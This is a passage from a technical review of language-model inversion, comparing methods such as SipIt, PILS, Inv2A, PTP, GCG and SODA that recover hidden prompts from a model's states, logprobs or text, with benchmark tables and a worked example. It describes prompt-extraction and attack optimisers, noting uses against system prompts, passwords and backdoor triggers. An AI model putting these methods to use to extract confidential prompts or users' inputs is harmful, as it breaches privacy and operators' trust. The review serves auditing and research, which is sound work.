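1. The auditor runs the model on *a*, *b* and *c* separately and compares each result with the first recorded state. Only *a* matches, so the prompt starts with *a*.
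2. The auditor runs the model on *a a*, *a b* and *a c* and compares the results with the second recorded state. Only *a b* matches, and the prompt is complete.

This takes at most 2 × 3 = 6 tests, while there are 3² = 9 possible two-token prompts. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, SipIt needs at most 20 × 50,257 = 1,005,140 tests, while a blind search through whole prompts would have 50,257²⁰ candidates, or about 10⁹⁴. This reduction depends on injectivity, which ensures that only one token can match at each position, so the auditor can accept a match and never has to go back.

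SipIt rarely gets near its worst case in practice because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It puts an adjustable vector in place of the unknown token, moves the vector to bring the model's state closer to the recorded one, and tests the real token nearest to the vector. If that token fails, SipIt rules it out and continues. On versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits, it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position, or roughly 60 tokens for Mistral and 270 for Llama.

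Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens. It recovered every token, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also recovered everything but took 65 minutes. HardPrompts, an earlier gradient method designed to find approximate prompts, took 102 minutes and recovered nothing. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so SipIt doesn't depend on the input being ordinary language, whereas a learned inverter relies on the kinds of prompts it saw in training.

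SipIt was slower on the larger models. Ten-token prompts took an average of 112 seconds on Mistral and 549 seconds on Llama, again with every token correct. At Llama's rate of 55 seconds per token, a system prompt of 1,000 tokens would take about 15 hours on one GPU if the time per token did not rise with length. That is practical for a single investigation but not for a large archive. The researchers timed SipIt only on prompts of up to 200 tokens, so estimates for longer prompts are extrapolations.

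### A slower search on GPT-2

Słowikowski and Majewski also recover tokens from left to right by adjusting a vector, but they test real tokens only after the adjustment has finished. Their method then tries the tokens nearest to the adjusted vector, closest first, and keeps the first that reproduces the recorded state. If none does, it keeps the nearest one and moves on to the next position.

They used the last-layer states of GPT-2 Small for ten-token extracts from web pages. With up to 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, they recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, a fifth of the vocabulary, they recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. They attribute the improvement mainly to the longer candidate list, though they also doubled the number of steps. Their records support this explanation, because when the method chose a wrong token,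 further steps typically failed to bring the vector close enough to the right one.

They also ran SipIt on the same 100 prompts as their own method:

| Method | Exact match (%) | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| SipIt | 100 | 0.65 |
| Gradient-based search, 1,000 steps | 73 | 17.8 |
| Gradient-based search, 2,000 steps | 96 | 30.6 |

SipIt is the better tool for recovering text, but the slower method is more informative about which tokens are hard to recover. Of its 542 wrong tokens, 417 were words or word pieces that begin with a space, and the most frequent failures included "the", "and", "of" and the comma. These common tokens have very similar embeddings, so a small error in the adjusted vector is enough to select the wrong one. The method recovered names, technical terms and digits more reliably. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that random passwords may therefore be easier to recover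 than ordinary prose, though they did not test any. However, each state depends on the tokens before it, so a wrong "the" near the start can spoil the recovery of a later name.

Their method also shows when it has failed. After choosing a token, they run the model on it and measure how far the resulting state is from the recorded one. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated difference was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones. Słowikowski and Majewski present this signal as an advantage over SipIt, but SipIt makes a similar comparison whenever it accepts a token. An auditor with the weights can check any proposed text this way, whatever method produced it. Few other forms of inversion allow such a direct check without the original prompt. The study's results cover only short English extracts and one small model.

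### Rounding and mismatched arithmetic

Computers store hidden states with limited precision, so the theorem's guarantee cannot hold for long prompts. The last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, and some prompts must share a state. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so tests on real text can still find no collisions.

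The safe amount of rounding depends on the distance between the two closest states. Von Strauss proves that a set of states stays distinct under any error smaller than half that distance, because two states can only meet if their combined movement covers the gap between them. Nikolaou and colleagues prove the matching result for SipIt, which still succeeds if the error at each position is less than half the smallest gap between the states of competing tokens.

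Von Strauss then rounded the stored states of several Llama and Qwen models, using prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. He found no collisions at eight bits per number, but at four bits Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in its deeper layers. His rounding method was deliberately crude, with one scale for a whole layer, so a more careful one might preserve more. Nikolaou and colleagues also tested four-bit models and found no collisions, but they rounded the weights rather than the states. A model with rounded weights can still give every prompt its own state, whereas rounding the states themselves can merge two that were distinct. A company that compresses its stored states heavily may therefore have destroyed some of the evidence, even if its model passes every collision test.

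Recomputing the states in a different number format also introduces errors. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared the hidden states of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, in two common 16-bit formats. The difference grew from 0.002 at the start of the model to 0.92 at the final layer. By comparison, half of Llama-3.1-8B's smallest final-layer distance is 0.31. These figures are only a rough guide, because they come from different models and because SipIt compares tokens that follow the same prefix instead of unrelated prompts. They do suggest that an auditor should record the number format along with the states and use the same format for the search. Otherwise, differences in the arithmetic might prevent the search from finding a match.

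### When only the last state is available

The theorem applies to the last state alone, but SipIt needs the states at all positions. Without the first state, the auditor can't confirm the first token before trying the second, and the number of candidates for a 20-token prompt grows back towards 10⁹⁴. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

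Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, considers injectivity a poor measure of what a state reveals. He argues that it is almost guaranteed on a finite collection of texts because the states have so many dimensions. He prefers to call a model invertible only if someone can find a working inverse with reasonable computing power, which he sets at about 24 hours on an H100 GPU. He trained small models to predict the next token, froze them, and trained a decoder to reconstruct 512-token inputs from the last state. The decoder recovered 5.0% of tokens from a transformer trained this way, barely more than the 4.7% it recovered from an untrained model. It recovered 33.5% from a transformer trained to reproduce its own input. This suggests that the decoder could recover more of the input when the state held it in an accessible form, and that ordinary next-token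 training did not put it in that form.

Shorter inputs are easier to recover. *Rep2Text* (2025) trained decoders on single last-token states from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and scored the recovered text with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap from 0 to 1. The score fell from about 0.60 for 8-token inputs to 0.36 for 64-token inputs. With a smaller Llama model, it was 0.30 at both 128 and 256 tokens, but the recovered text usually kept the general topic. So a stored last-token state might reveal that a user asked about an illness, but not their exact words.

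A single hidden state is more useful for checking a suspected prompt than for finding an unknown one. If a company claims its model received a certain prompt, an auditor with the weights can run the model on that prompt once and compare the resulting state with the recorded one. A close match would be strong evidence for the claim, since no one has found two ordinary prompts that share a state at full precision. A clear mismatch would mean the prompt, the weights or the arithmetic differed from what the company described.

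## Training a model to predict the prompt

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can't test tokens one by one against stored hidden states, as SipIt does, but can instead train a second model, a *learned inverter*, to predict the prompt from the output. The auditor runs the target model on a large set of prompts and records the outputs, then trains the inverter on these pairs, with the output as its input and the prompt as the answer it should produce. Training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards each inversion takes about as long as an ordinary chatbot reply.

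Given an output *y*, a well-trained inverter approximates P(*x*|*y*), the probability that the prompt was *x*. By Bayes' rule,

P(x | y) ∝ P(y | x) × P(x)

P(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the target model produces the output *y* from the prompt *x*, so it reflects the evidence in the output. P(*x*) is how common the prompt is in the inverter's training data. When the output reveals little about a word in the prompt, the inverter's guess depends mainly on P(*x*), and it fills in the word that was usual in training. This makes it more accurate on ordinary questions but less accurate on unusual ones.

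### Reading one distribution

L2T predicts the prompt from the probabilities for the answer's first token. Morris and colleagues trained it on Instructions-2M, a set of user and system prompts from public collections such as Alpaca, ShareGPT and Chatbot Arena. The inverter is T5-base, a Google model with 222 million parameters. T5's encoder turns a text into vectors, and its decoder writes a new text from them.

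T5 takes a sequence of word vectors with 768 numbers each, but Llama 2 outputs a single list of 32,000 probabilities. Morris and colleagues took the logarithms, split the list into 42 pieces and passed each piece through its own small network. They split the list because compressing it into a single vector would lose information. T5 then received the 42 results in place of word vectors.

L2T recovered 27% of prompts exactly on Llama 2 and 23% on the chat version. No other method in the same paper came close on the chat model. GPT-4, shown examples of likely tokens and the matching prompts, recovered no prompt exactly. A T5 model trained on the text of the answers also recovered none exactly, although it often found the right words (token F1 of 65). A text-only inverter can do better with more text. In Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024), O2P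 recovered 21% of prompts exactly from 64 responses to each.

### Reading further into the answer

For PILS, Nazir and colleagues kept T5-base and the same prompts, but gave the inverter the logprobs for many successive output tokens. This was practical because each token's distribution compresses without loss to a few thousand numbers. A small adapter network converts each compressed vector to T5's input width. Even compressed, the data for 16 output tokens from each of two million prompts filled more than 500 gigabytes, and training took about a week on four GPUs.

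With a single output token, PILS did about as well as L2T on the base version of Llama 2 (27.0% against 26.6%), so its improvement over L2T comes almost entirely from the later tokens. On Llama 2 Chat, exact match rose from 24% with one token to 41% with 16. The best version, trained on 32 tokens and tested on 64, reached 51%. It also recovered 60% of the prompts in Alpaca Code, a set of programming tasks outside its training data, compared with 17% for O2P, the best earlier inverter.

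Later tokens help because models tend to echo their prompts. When asked for a Python script to average the numbers in an array, Llama 2 Chat restated the task almost word for word before giving the script, and PILS recovered the prompt exactly. The first token of such an answer is just "Sure". Nazir and colleagues tracked the probability that PILS gave to each word of a prompt as they added output tokens. In one case, "afraid" became recoverable when the target model wrote "fear". But "felt" became recoverable when the model wrote "have", though the two words have no obvious connection, so PILS evidently uses more than repeated words.

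An auditor can benefit from a longer answer without retraining the inverter. When Nazir and colleagues gave an inverter trained on 16 tokens 32 tokens at test time, the share of code prompts it recovered exactly rose from 23% to 57%. The benefit eventually levels off, and an inverter trained on one token doesn't improve with more.

### Why chat models are often harder

Developers turn a base model, which continues text, into a chat model by *post-training* it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Nazir and colleagues argue that post-training makes inversion harder because chat models learn to paraphrase a prompt instead of repeating it. They tested inverters on three target models, training the inverters on 16 tokens and then giving them 32. The exact-match percentages are below. Anthropic HH is a set of requests to a chatbot, many of them toxic.

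| Target model | Instructions-2M | Alpaca Code | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (base) | 51.2 | 48.1 | 35.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 32.6 | 21.6 | 5.1 |

Llama 3's 33% should therefore be compared with Llama 2 Chat's 45%, not with the 51% that PILS reached with more output. Nazir and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's more thorough post-training explains the rest of the gap. Two other differences may also contribute. They trained the Llama 3 inverter for 50 passes over the data instead of 100, and Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large.

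Comparing Llama 2 with its chat version is a cleaner test, and it shows that post-training doesn't always make prompts harder to recover. Post-training cut recovery on Anthropic HH by almost three quarters but raised it on code. Both results could be explained by how much the output repeats the prompt. A chat model often restates a programming task before starting on it, whereas a refusal consists largely of stock phrases that would fit many different questions.

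An auditor may not need an inverter for a base model. Morris and colleagues tried various requests to repeat the prompt, and the best ones recovered 62% of the code prompts and 65% of the Anthropic HH prompts from base Llama 2. They picked the best requests after seeing the results, so these figures are somewhat inflated. The same requests recovered no prompts from the chat version.

### Inv2A: using the target model as the decoder

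PILS needs logprobs, but two newer designs can work from the text of a single answer. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a model's internal representations already connect prompts with answers, and that an inverter could use the same connection backwards. Just feeding GPT-2's answers back into GPT-2 doesn't work (BLEU was under 5). The paper's method, Inv2A, therefore adds a trained T5 encoder that converts the answer into vectors the target model can take as input. The target model, with its weights frozen, then writes the prompt.

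Ye and colleagues train the encoder in two stages. They first sample several answers to each prompt and teach the encoder to give answers to the same prompt similar vectors. For an answer *y* and another answer *y⁺* to the same prompt, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(sim(y, y⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(y, y′)/τ) ]

Here sim is the inner product of two answers' vectors, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over a pool of answers *y′* to this and other prompts. The loss falls as the vector for *y* moves closer to the one for *y⁺* and away from those for answers to other prompts, which should remove from the vectors details of wording unrelated to the prompt. The second stage trains the encoder on pairs of answers and prompts, as with any other inverter.

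Inv2A was tested on eight collections of user prompts, with 15,000 training prompts from each and Llama 2 Chat as the target. On average, it recovered 10.4% of prompts exactly, with a BLEU score of 42. O2P, also limited to one answer, recovered 4.0% exactly, with a BLEU score of 35. L2T recovered 0.05%.

Ye and colleagues trained all three inverters on the same small collections, so the comparison is a reasonable test of learning from little data. It doesn't show how well L2T works with the 2.33 million prompts it was designed for, and it leaves out PILS. It also favored Inv2A, whose decoder is the target model. Ye and colleagues had fine-tuned that model on 50,000 examples from each collection before the tests, so part of Inv2A had already been trained on more than three times as many relevant examples as the T5 models it was compared with.

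Follow-up tests in the Inv2A paper also weaken the case for using the target model's representations. Replacing the decoder with Qwen2, an unrelated model, lowered BLEU only from 35.2 to 33.4. Inv2A seems to need a capable language model as its decoder, but not necessarily the one under investigation. BLEU fell much further, to 16.5, when the decoder received only the encoder's vectors and not the answer's original text.

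Inv2A runs the target model, so an auditor needs that model's weights, and they have to closely match those of the model that gave the answer. When the target was a version of Llama 2 Chat with weights compressed to four bits, Inv2A's lead over O2P shrank to one BLEU point.

### PTP: predicting text backwards

Suhail and colleagues (July 2026) do without the weights and almost without collected prompts. Their inverter, PTP, learns mostly from text that the target model writes itself. For the small model Qwen3-0.6B, they work as follows:

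1. They start the model from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary and let it write on to a length of 256 tokens.
2. They reverse the order of the tokens in every text.
3. They train a new model of the same design, starting from random weights, to predict the next token of the reversed texts, which is the previous token of the originals.
4. They fine-tune it on 400 ShareGPT prompts and the target model's responses, also reversed.

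One pass over the vocabulary produces about 38 million tokens and takes an hour on a single A100 GPU. Each pass samples new texts, which worked better than reusing the old ones.

To invert an answer, PTP takes its tokens in reverse and continues from there. After the answer "Lima", it might produce a question mark, then "Peru", "of", "capital" and so on, back to "What". For a prompt of *n* tokens, this amounts to

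P(x | y) = Πₜ P(xₜ | xₜ₊₁, …, xₙ, y)

To recover the exact tokens, the auditor also needs the target model's tokenizer.

Suhail and colleagues report an exact match of 64.77% for PTP on 100 ShareGPT prompts, compared with 25.44% for O2P. This is higher than the figure for PILS, which needs much more access, but the two may not be comparable. The 64.77% can't be the share of the 100 prompts that PTP recovered perfectly in a single run, because that would be a whole number. The share of perfect recoveries also can't exceed the average token F1, which the paper gives as 63.64, because each perfect recovery has an F1 of 100. The paper's histograms show exact-match scores between zero and one for individual prompts, which suggests that the measure gives partial credit, perhaps for each token in the right position.

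O2P's scores also suggest that papers measure exact match differently. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* left exact match out of its ShareGPT results because it was close to zero, even with 64 responses per prompt. Suhail and colleagues report almost 20% for a version of O2P with no ShareGPT training. The two papers inverted different target models, but a more generous measure more likely explains most of the gap. PTP's 65% and PILS's 51% are not comparable.

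The two methods are closer on other measures. PTP had the higher BLEU score, 63 to 41. O2P scored higher on both measures of similarity in meaning and on ROUGE-L (70 to 67), which rewards the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. In the histograms, PTP's recoveries fall into two groups, a large one that is nearly perfect and a smaller one that is far from correct. O2P seems to produce fewer perfect recoveries but more that are close.

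PTP's lead also depends on those 400 ShareGPT prompts. When Suhail and colleagues fine-tuned PTP on 30,000 prompts from Instructions-2M instead, its BLEU on ShareGPT fell from 63 to 26. O2P, trained on 30,000 prompts from the same collection, scored 34. They argue that fine-tuning mostly teaches PTP how to format a prompt, but a change of formatting is unlikely to cut the score by more than half. The self-written text matters too, since PTP failed to learn a useful mapping from the 400 prompts alone.

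### Reusing an inverter on another model

An auditor of a closed model may have to use an inverter trained on an open one. So far, inverters have transferred poorly, even within one family of models. L2T's token F1 fell from 76 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, which it was trained on, to about 43 on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. When Morris and colleagues trained a separate inverter for each size of GPT-2, the scores were within one BLEU point of each other, so size itself wasn't the obstacle.

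PILS also has to handle other models' different vocabularies. Nazir and colleagues took the logprobs of tokens that both models share, then found the Llama 2 hidden state that would most closely produce them. They gave PILS the outputs that Llama 2 would have computed from that state. Its F1 was 47 on the larger Llama 2 and 38 on Mistral 7B Instruct, compared with 84 on the model it was trained to invert. O2P, which uses only text, scored 61 on Mistral. Nazir and colleagues suspect that PILS learns numerical details specific to one model, whereas an inverter that sees only text has to learn from wording and meaning, which vary less between models.

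Inverters that use text also become less precise on models they weren't trained on. Inv2A's encoder, moved from Llama 2 to Qwen2-7B without retraining, recovered under 1% of prompts exactly. PTP's BLEU fell from 63 to 17 on responses from Llama 2 Chat. In one test with GPT-4o, the original question was about how to approach competitors to find out their pricing strategies, and PTP returned a question about trends in pricing strategies and ways to gain market share. An auditor could learn the subject of a hidden prompt from such output, but should not rely on the details.

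### Plausible guesses

Even on its own target model, an inverter can produce a convincing prompt that is partly invented. One prompt in Morris and colleagues' test asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in 1937, the year he published *Of Mice and Men*. L2T returned a question about whether J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*, published in 1951, won the Pulitzer Prize that year. The structure of the question is right, so the probabilities evidently contained it, but they did not favour either title. L2T substituted another famous American novel, and T5's pretraining supplied that novel's correct publication year. The error is harder to spot because the details of the recovered question are consistent with each other.

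PILS made a similar addition to a request for an email about vacation plans. Its version put the vacation next month, a detail that appears in neither the prompt nor the part of the answer that Nazir and colleagues print. It also ended with the label "Output:", probably left over from the format of its training prompts. Inv2A changed a database query for names that start with "A" into one for names that contain "A", which would be a substantive error in an audit of what a program was told to do.

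PTP produced the most misleading example. The original question was whether it is appropriate to coordinate prices with competitors, but PTP reconstructed it as a question about a product "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier". An investigator who took this literally might conclude that the user was planning to cheat a business partner.

Sampling several guesses shows how uncertain the inverter is, but not which guess is right. Suhail and colleagues list seven reconstructions of one prompt about competitors' prices. All seven sound like something a user might ask, but only the third is exactly correct. An auditor who has the target model's weights can rank such guesses by how likely the model is to produce the observed answer from each one. Ye and colleagues built a version of this check into Inv2A, where it raised BLEU by less than one point.

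### Random strings and ordinary prompts

Skapars and colleagues tested how well an inverter works when it can't rely on patterns in typical prompts. They trained a small T5 model on 400,000 strings of random tokens and the outputs TinyStories-33M produced from them, then tested it on new random strings of one to ten tokens. Given all the logits for one output token, the inverter recovered 3.9% of the strings. SODA, which uses the model's weights to search for the input, recovered 79.5% from the same logits, so the logits contained enough information to identify most of the strings, but the inverter had not learned to extract it. A tenth of the test strings were one token long, and the inverter may have recovered few others. Given 25 tokens of output text instead of logits, the inverter recovered 0.5% and SODA 3.6%.

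Natural prompts are easier to recover than random strings because they are partly predictable. A token picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,257 carries log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits of information, so a random ten-token string carries 156 bits, all of which the inverter must get from the output. In ordinary English, grammar and context rule out most words at each position, so the inverter needs far less information from the output, and P(*x*) supplies the rest. T5 was also pretrained on English text, which helps with natural prompts but not with random tokens.

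In a further test, Skapars and colleagues trained text-only inverters on random strings, Reddit comments or children's stories, and tested each on all three. The target model had itself learned from children's stories. The percentages recovered exactly from 25 output tokens were:

| Trained on | Tested on random strings | Tested on Reddit comments | Tested on children's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
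| Random strings | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Reddit comments | 0.3 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| Children's stories | 0.2 | 9.9 | 29.4 |

When trained and tested on natural text, the same kind of inverter recovered 18 to 59 times as many inputs as it did on random strings. Training it on one kind of natural text and testing it on the other reduced recoveries by between a third and two thirds. PILS similarly recovered 51% of prompts like those in its training set but only 13% of those from Anthropic HH. It also recovered 60% of code prompts, so unfamiliar prompts aren't always harder to recover, particularly when they are formulaic and the answers restate them.

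The 3.9% result is therefore a poor guide to how well learned inverters handle everyday questions. The inverter in that test was also about a quarter of the size of L2T's and had a sixth as many training examples. The result is more relevant to passwords, identity numbers and backdoor triggers, which can be almost as unpredictable as random tokens. An inverter might recover all the words around a password but get the password itself wrong.

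## Searching for the input with access to the weights

An auditor who has the target model's weights can test candidate inputs one after another and use each result to choose a better one, while a learned inverter produces its guess without testing it. In 2024, Skapars and colleagues argued for such searches, noting that Morris and colleagues had tried only trained inverters before ruling out exact inversion without additional information. The first search by Skapars and colleagues used text alone and recovered no inputs exactly. Their later algorithm, SODA, can also use logits, and with them it recovers most short inputs.

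### What the search minimises

Skapars and colleagues treat inversion as a minimisation problem. A function φ measures how far the output of a candidate *x′* is from the observed output *y*, and the search looks for the candidate with the lowest score:

x* = arg min φ(f(x′), y)

For the minimum to identify the true input *x*, φ should meet two conditions:

1. If x′ = x, then φ = 0.
2. If x′ ≠ x, then φ > 0.

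Under the first condition, if every possible candidate scores above zero, the model can't have produced *y*. Under the second, a candidate that scores zero must be the true input.

When the auditor has only text, the score is

φ_text = Σᵢ [ maxₐ p(a | x′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − p(yᵢ | x′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ]

At each position in the output, φ_text measures how far the observed token's probability falls below that of the model's most probable token. If the model always outputs the most probable token, the true input scores zero, so φ_text meets the first condition, but it doesn't meet the second. TinyStories-33M outputs "You should be ashamed of yourself" both for "Did Brad Pitt die 2022?" and for a string of word fragments ending in "decre grossziewic". Both inputs score zero, so an auditor can't tell from the score which one somebody typed. If the system sampled its output tokens at random, even the first condition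 can fail, because a sampled token need not be the most probable one.

When the auditor has logits, the score is the distance *d* between the candidate's logits and the observed ones:

φ_logit = Σᵢ d( ℓ(x′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁), ℓ(x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) )

The true input again scores zero, even if the output was sampled randomly, because the formula compares logits that follow the same observed tokens. The second condition should also hold when all the logits are available, because two different prompts almost certainly give different final hidden states, and a complete set of logits normally determines the hidden state. With only a few logits per token, or with rounded values, the score separates inputs less sharply.

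### Why gradients don't apply directly

Trying every input is impractical beyond one token. TinyStories-33M has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives 2.5 billion two-token inputs and about 10⁴⁷ ten-token inputs. The search therefore needs a way to choose which candidates to try next.

When developers train a model, they use gradients to determine how to adjust its weights. A gradient measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in a number, such as a weight. But a token can't change by a tiny amount. Tokens 5,000 and 5,001 in the vocabulary may be unrelated words, and no token lies between them.

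A model normally looks up a token's embedding by its row number in a table, and a lookup has no gradient. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains the usual workaround, which is to multiply the table by a *one-hot vector*, a list with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. This returns the same embedding but has a gradient, which estimates how the loss would change if any given vocabulary token received slightly more weight at any given position. The estimate is reliable only for small changes. Replacing a token changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which may be too large a change for the estimate to be accurate.

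The output side has a similar problem, because choosing the most probable token is also a discontinuous step. Jones and colleagues avoided it by maximising the log-probability of the output they wanted. If the probability of the whole output exceeds one half, every token in it must be the most probable one at that point, so greedy decoding is certain to produce that output.

### Earlier searches

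*Greedy Coordinate Gradient* (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, works only with real tokens. It starts from a random input and uses the gradient to rank possible replacements for the token at each position. It then builds hundreds of candidates, each with one token swapped for a highly ranked replacement, runs the model on all of them, and keeps the best.

ARCA, an algorithm by Jones and colleagues, works through the prompt's token positions in order. At each position, it tries several random tokens and averages their gradients, because a single gradient is a poor guide to tokens with very different embeddings. It then tests the highest-ranked tokens. The averaging seems to help. In searches for prompts that would make GPT-2 produce a given three-token toxic phrase, ARCA succeeded in 58% of attempts, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt, an older method that uses one gradient.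 Both figures exclude phrases for which no run of any algorithm found a prompt.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, which is listed as HardPrompts in the SipIt comparison. PEZ keeps an adjustable vector at each position. At every step, it finds the real tokens nearest to these vectors, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses that gradient to update the adjustable vectors. Small changes can therefore add up over many steps until a different token becomes the nearest.

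*Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced PIA, a method for recovering prompts from the hidden states that computers exchange when they run a model together. PIA adjusts vectors directly, keeping them within the range of real embeddings and applying a penalty for distance from the nearest one. It then goes through the positions once and tries real tokens close to each vector.

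GCG's attempt to recover the Brad Pitt question shows how such a search can get stuck. Given the logits, it ended at "Did Brad swimming MOV die?" To reach the true question from there, it would have to replace "swimming" and "MOV" and move "die" one place to the left. GCG replaces one token at a time and keeps a replacement only if the score improves, so it may be unable to make these changes. This weakness matters less when the goal is an input with a certain effect, which is what GCG was designed to find.

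### How SODA works

SODA stands for Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam. Instead of choosing a token for each position, it starts with a mixture of all tokens and gradually concentrates the mixture. One search proceeds as follows:

1. SODA gives each position a list of adjustable numbers *z*, one for every token in the vocabulary, all starting at zero.
2. It converts each list into weights that add up to one, blends the token embeddings in those proportions, and runs the model on the blends.
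3. It compares the resulting logits with the observed ones and computes the gradient of the score with respect to every *z*.
4. It changes each *z* using a modified version of Adam, a standard optimisation method, and then shrinks all of them by a few per cent. This shrinking is the *decay*.
5. It takes the token with the highest *z* at each position and runs the model on these real tokens. If their score is zero, apart from numerical error, it stops and returns them.
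6. At regular intervals, typically every 50 steps, it clears Adam's memory of past gradients. At longer intervals, typically every 1,500 steps, it also replaces every *z* with a small random number and in effect starts again.

SODA repeats steps 2 to 6 up to 100,000 times. The weights in step 2 come from the softmax function with a temperature τ:

hⱼ = exp(zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ)

A low temperature such as 0.05 exaggerates small differences between the numbers, so a token needs only a slight lead to dominate the blend.

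The early check in step 5 saves a great deal of time. The blends might take a very large number of steps to become pure tokens, or might never do so, but the right tokens can have the largest share long before then.

Adam keeps two running averages for each adjustable number, one of its gradient *g* and one of the squared gradient. SODA's update, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

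m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

z ← λ(z − γm/√v)

γ is the learning rate, λ is the decay, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly past gradients lose weight in the averages. Dividing by √*v* makes step size largely independent of gradient size. With λ = 0.98, a token's lead halves in about 34 steps unless new gradients renew it, so SODA can abandon a token that looked promising early on.

Both averages start at zero and are too small at first. Standard Adam corrects for this, and *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the method, warns that leaving out the correction can make the first steps much larger. SODA leaves it out on purpose. *AdamD* (2021) notes that the correction is equivalent to a change in the learning rate, which makes the effect of omitting it easy to calculate. At step *t* after a reset, SODA's steps are larger than standard Adam's by a factor of

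(1 − β₁ᵗ) / √(1 − β₂ᵗ)

For β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.995, the factor is 1.4 at the first step, rises to 3.0 by the twelfth, and falls to 2.1 by the fiftieth, when the next reset restarts the cycle. The resets therefore produce regular bursts of large steps, which can move the search out of a dead end.

### Two steps of a small search

A toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "cats", "dogs" and "sleep", whose embeddings are the single numbers 1, 2 and 4. It takes two tokens and computes two logits, the sum of their embeddings and the second embedding minus the first. The hidden input is "dogs sleep", so the observed logits are 4 + 2 = 6 and 4 − 2 = 2. SODA here uses the settings (γ = 0.03, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.995, τ = 0.05, λ = 0.98) that Skapars and colleagues chose for Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small open model.

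At the start, every token has a weight of one third, so both positions hold a blended embedding of (1 + 2 + 4)/3 = 2.33. The model computes logits of 4.67 and 0. The score is the squared distance, (4.67 − 6)² + (0 − 2)² = 5.78.

According to the gradient, the score would fall if the first blend were smaller and the second larger. The update therefore raises *z* for the tokens with embeddings below 2.33 in the first position, "cats" and "dogs", and only for "sleep" in the second. The size of Adam's first step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so each of these *z* values rises by 0.03 × 1.41 = 0.042 and each of the others falls by the same amount. The decay then takes off 2%.

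Because the temperature is low, these small changes shift the weights a lot. In the second position, the weight on "sleep" rises from 33% to 73%. In the first, "cats" and "dogs" are tied at 46%. If the program breaks the tie in favour of "cats", the early check runs the model on "cats sleep". This gives logits of 5 and 3 and a score of 2, so the search continues.

The first blend is now 1.72, which is too low, so the gradient pushes it towards "dogs" and away from "cats". After the second update, "dogs" leads in the first position and "sleep" still leads in the second. The check runs the model on "dogs sleep" and gets exactly 6 and 2, so the search ends even though the blends are still far from pure tokens.

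A real search has tens of thousands of candidate tokens for each position, and its first update can only sort them into favoured and disfavoured. Distinguishing the favoured tokens from one another takes many more updates, especially when the best token in one position depends on the tokens in the others.

### Results on random inputs

For their main benchmark, Skapars and colleagues drew 10,000 inputs of random tokens, 1,000 for each length from one to ten, and gave SODA all the logits for a single output token from TinyStories-33M. SODA recovered 79.5% of the inputs exactly. PIA, the best earlier method in the comparison, recovered 19.7%, and GCG recovered 11.8%.

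GCG and SODA had similar computing budgets. GCG tested 700 candidates in each of 700 rounds, or about 490,000 forward runs of the model per input. A full SODA search uses 200,000 forward runs and 100,000 gradients. Each gradient takes roughly as much computation as two forward runs, so the total is equivalent to about 400,000 runs. SODA's advantage therefore comes from using its computation more efficiently.

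Failed searches are of little use even as approximations of the input. SODA placed 83.8% of tokens correctly on average, only slightly more than the share of inputs it recovered in full. This implies that it got only about a fifth of the tokens right when it failed, and the same calculation for GCG gives almost the same result. A learned inverter's wrong answer often preserves the topic of an ordinary prompt, whereas a wrong answer from SODA may reveal almost nothing.

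The researchers also removed parts of SODA to see which ones mattered:

| Version of the search | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Full SODA | 79.5 |
| With Adam's usual correction restored | 45.5 |
| Without resets | 44.2 |
| Without decay | 20.0 |
| Without any of these three changes | 23.4 |
| Standard Adam on embedding vectors, with no token weights | 24.6 |

Blending tokens helps only because it makes the other changes possible. On its own, it did no better than adjusting the embedding vectors directly. The other changes also depend on each other. Without decay, the search did slightly worse with resets and larger steps than with plain Adam, perhaps because tokens that dominated the blend early could then stay dominant.

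Skapars and colleagues conclude that searching a continuous space works better than moving between real inputs, as GCG does. The simple embedding search recovered twice as many inputs as GCG, which supports this conclusion. But it also beat PIA, which searches the same continuous space with extra constraints, so the details of the optimisation seem to matter at least as much as the choice of space.

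### Ordinary text and the fluency penalty

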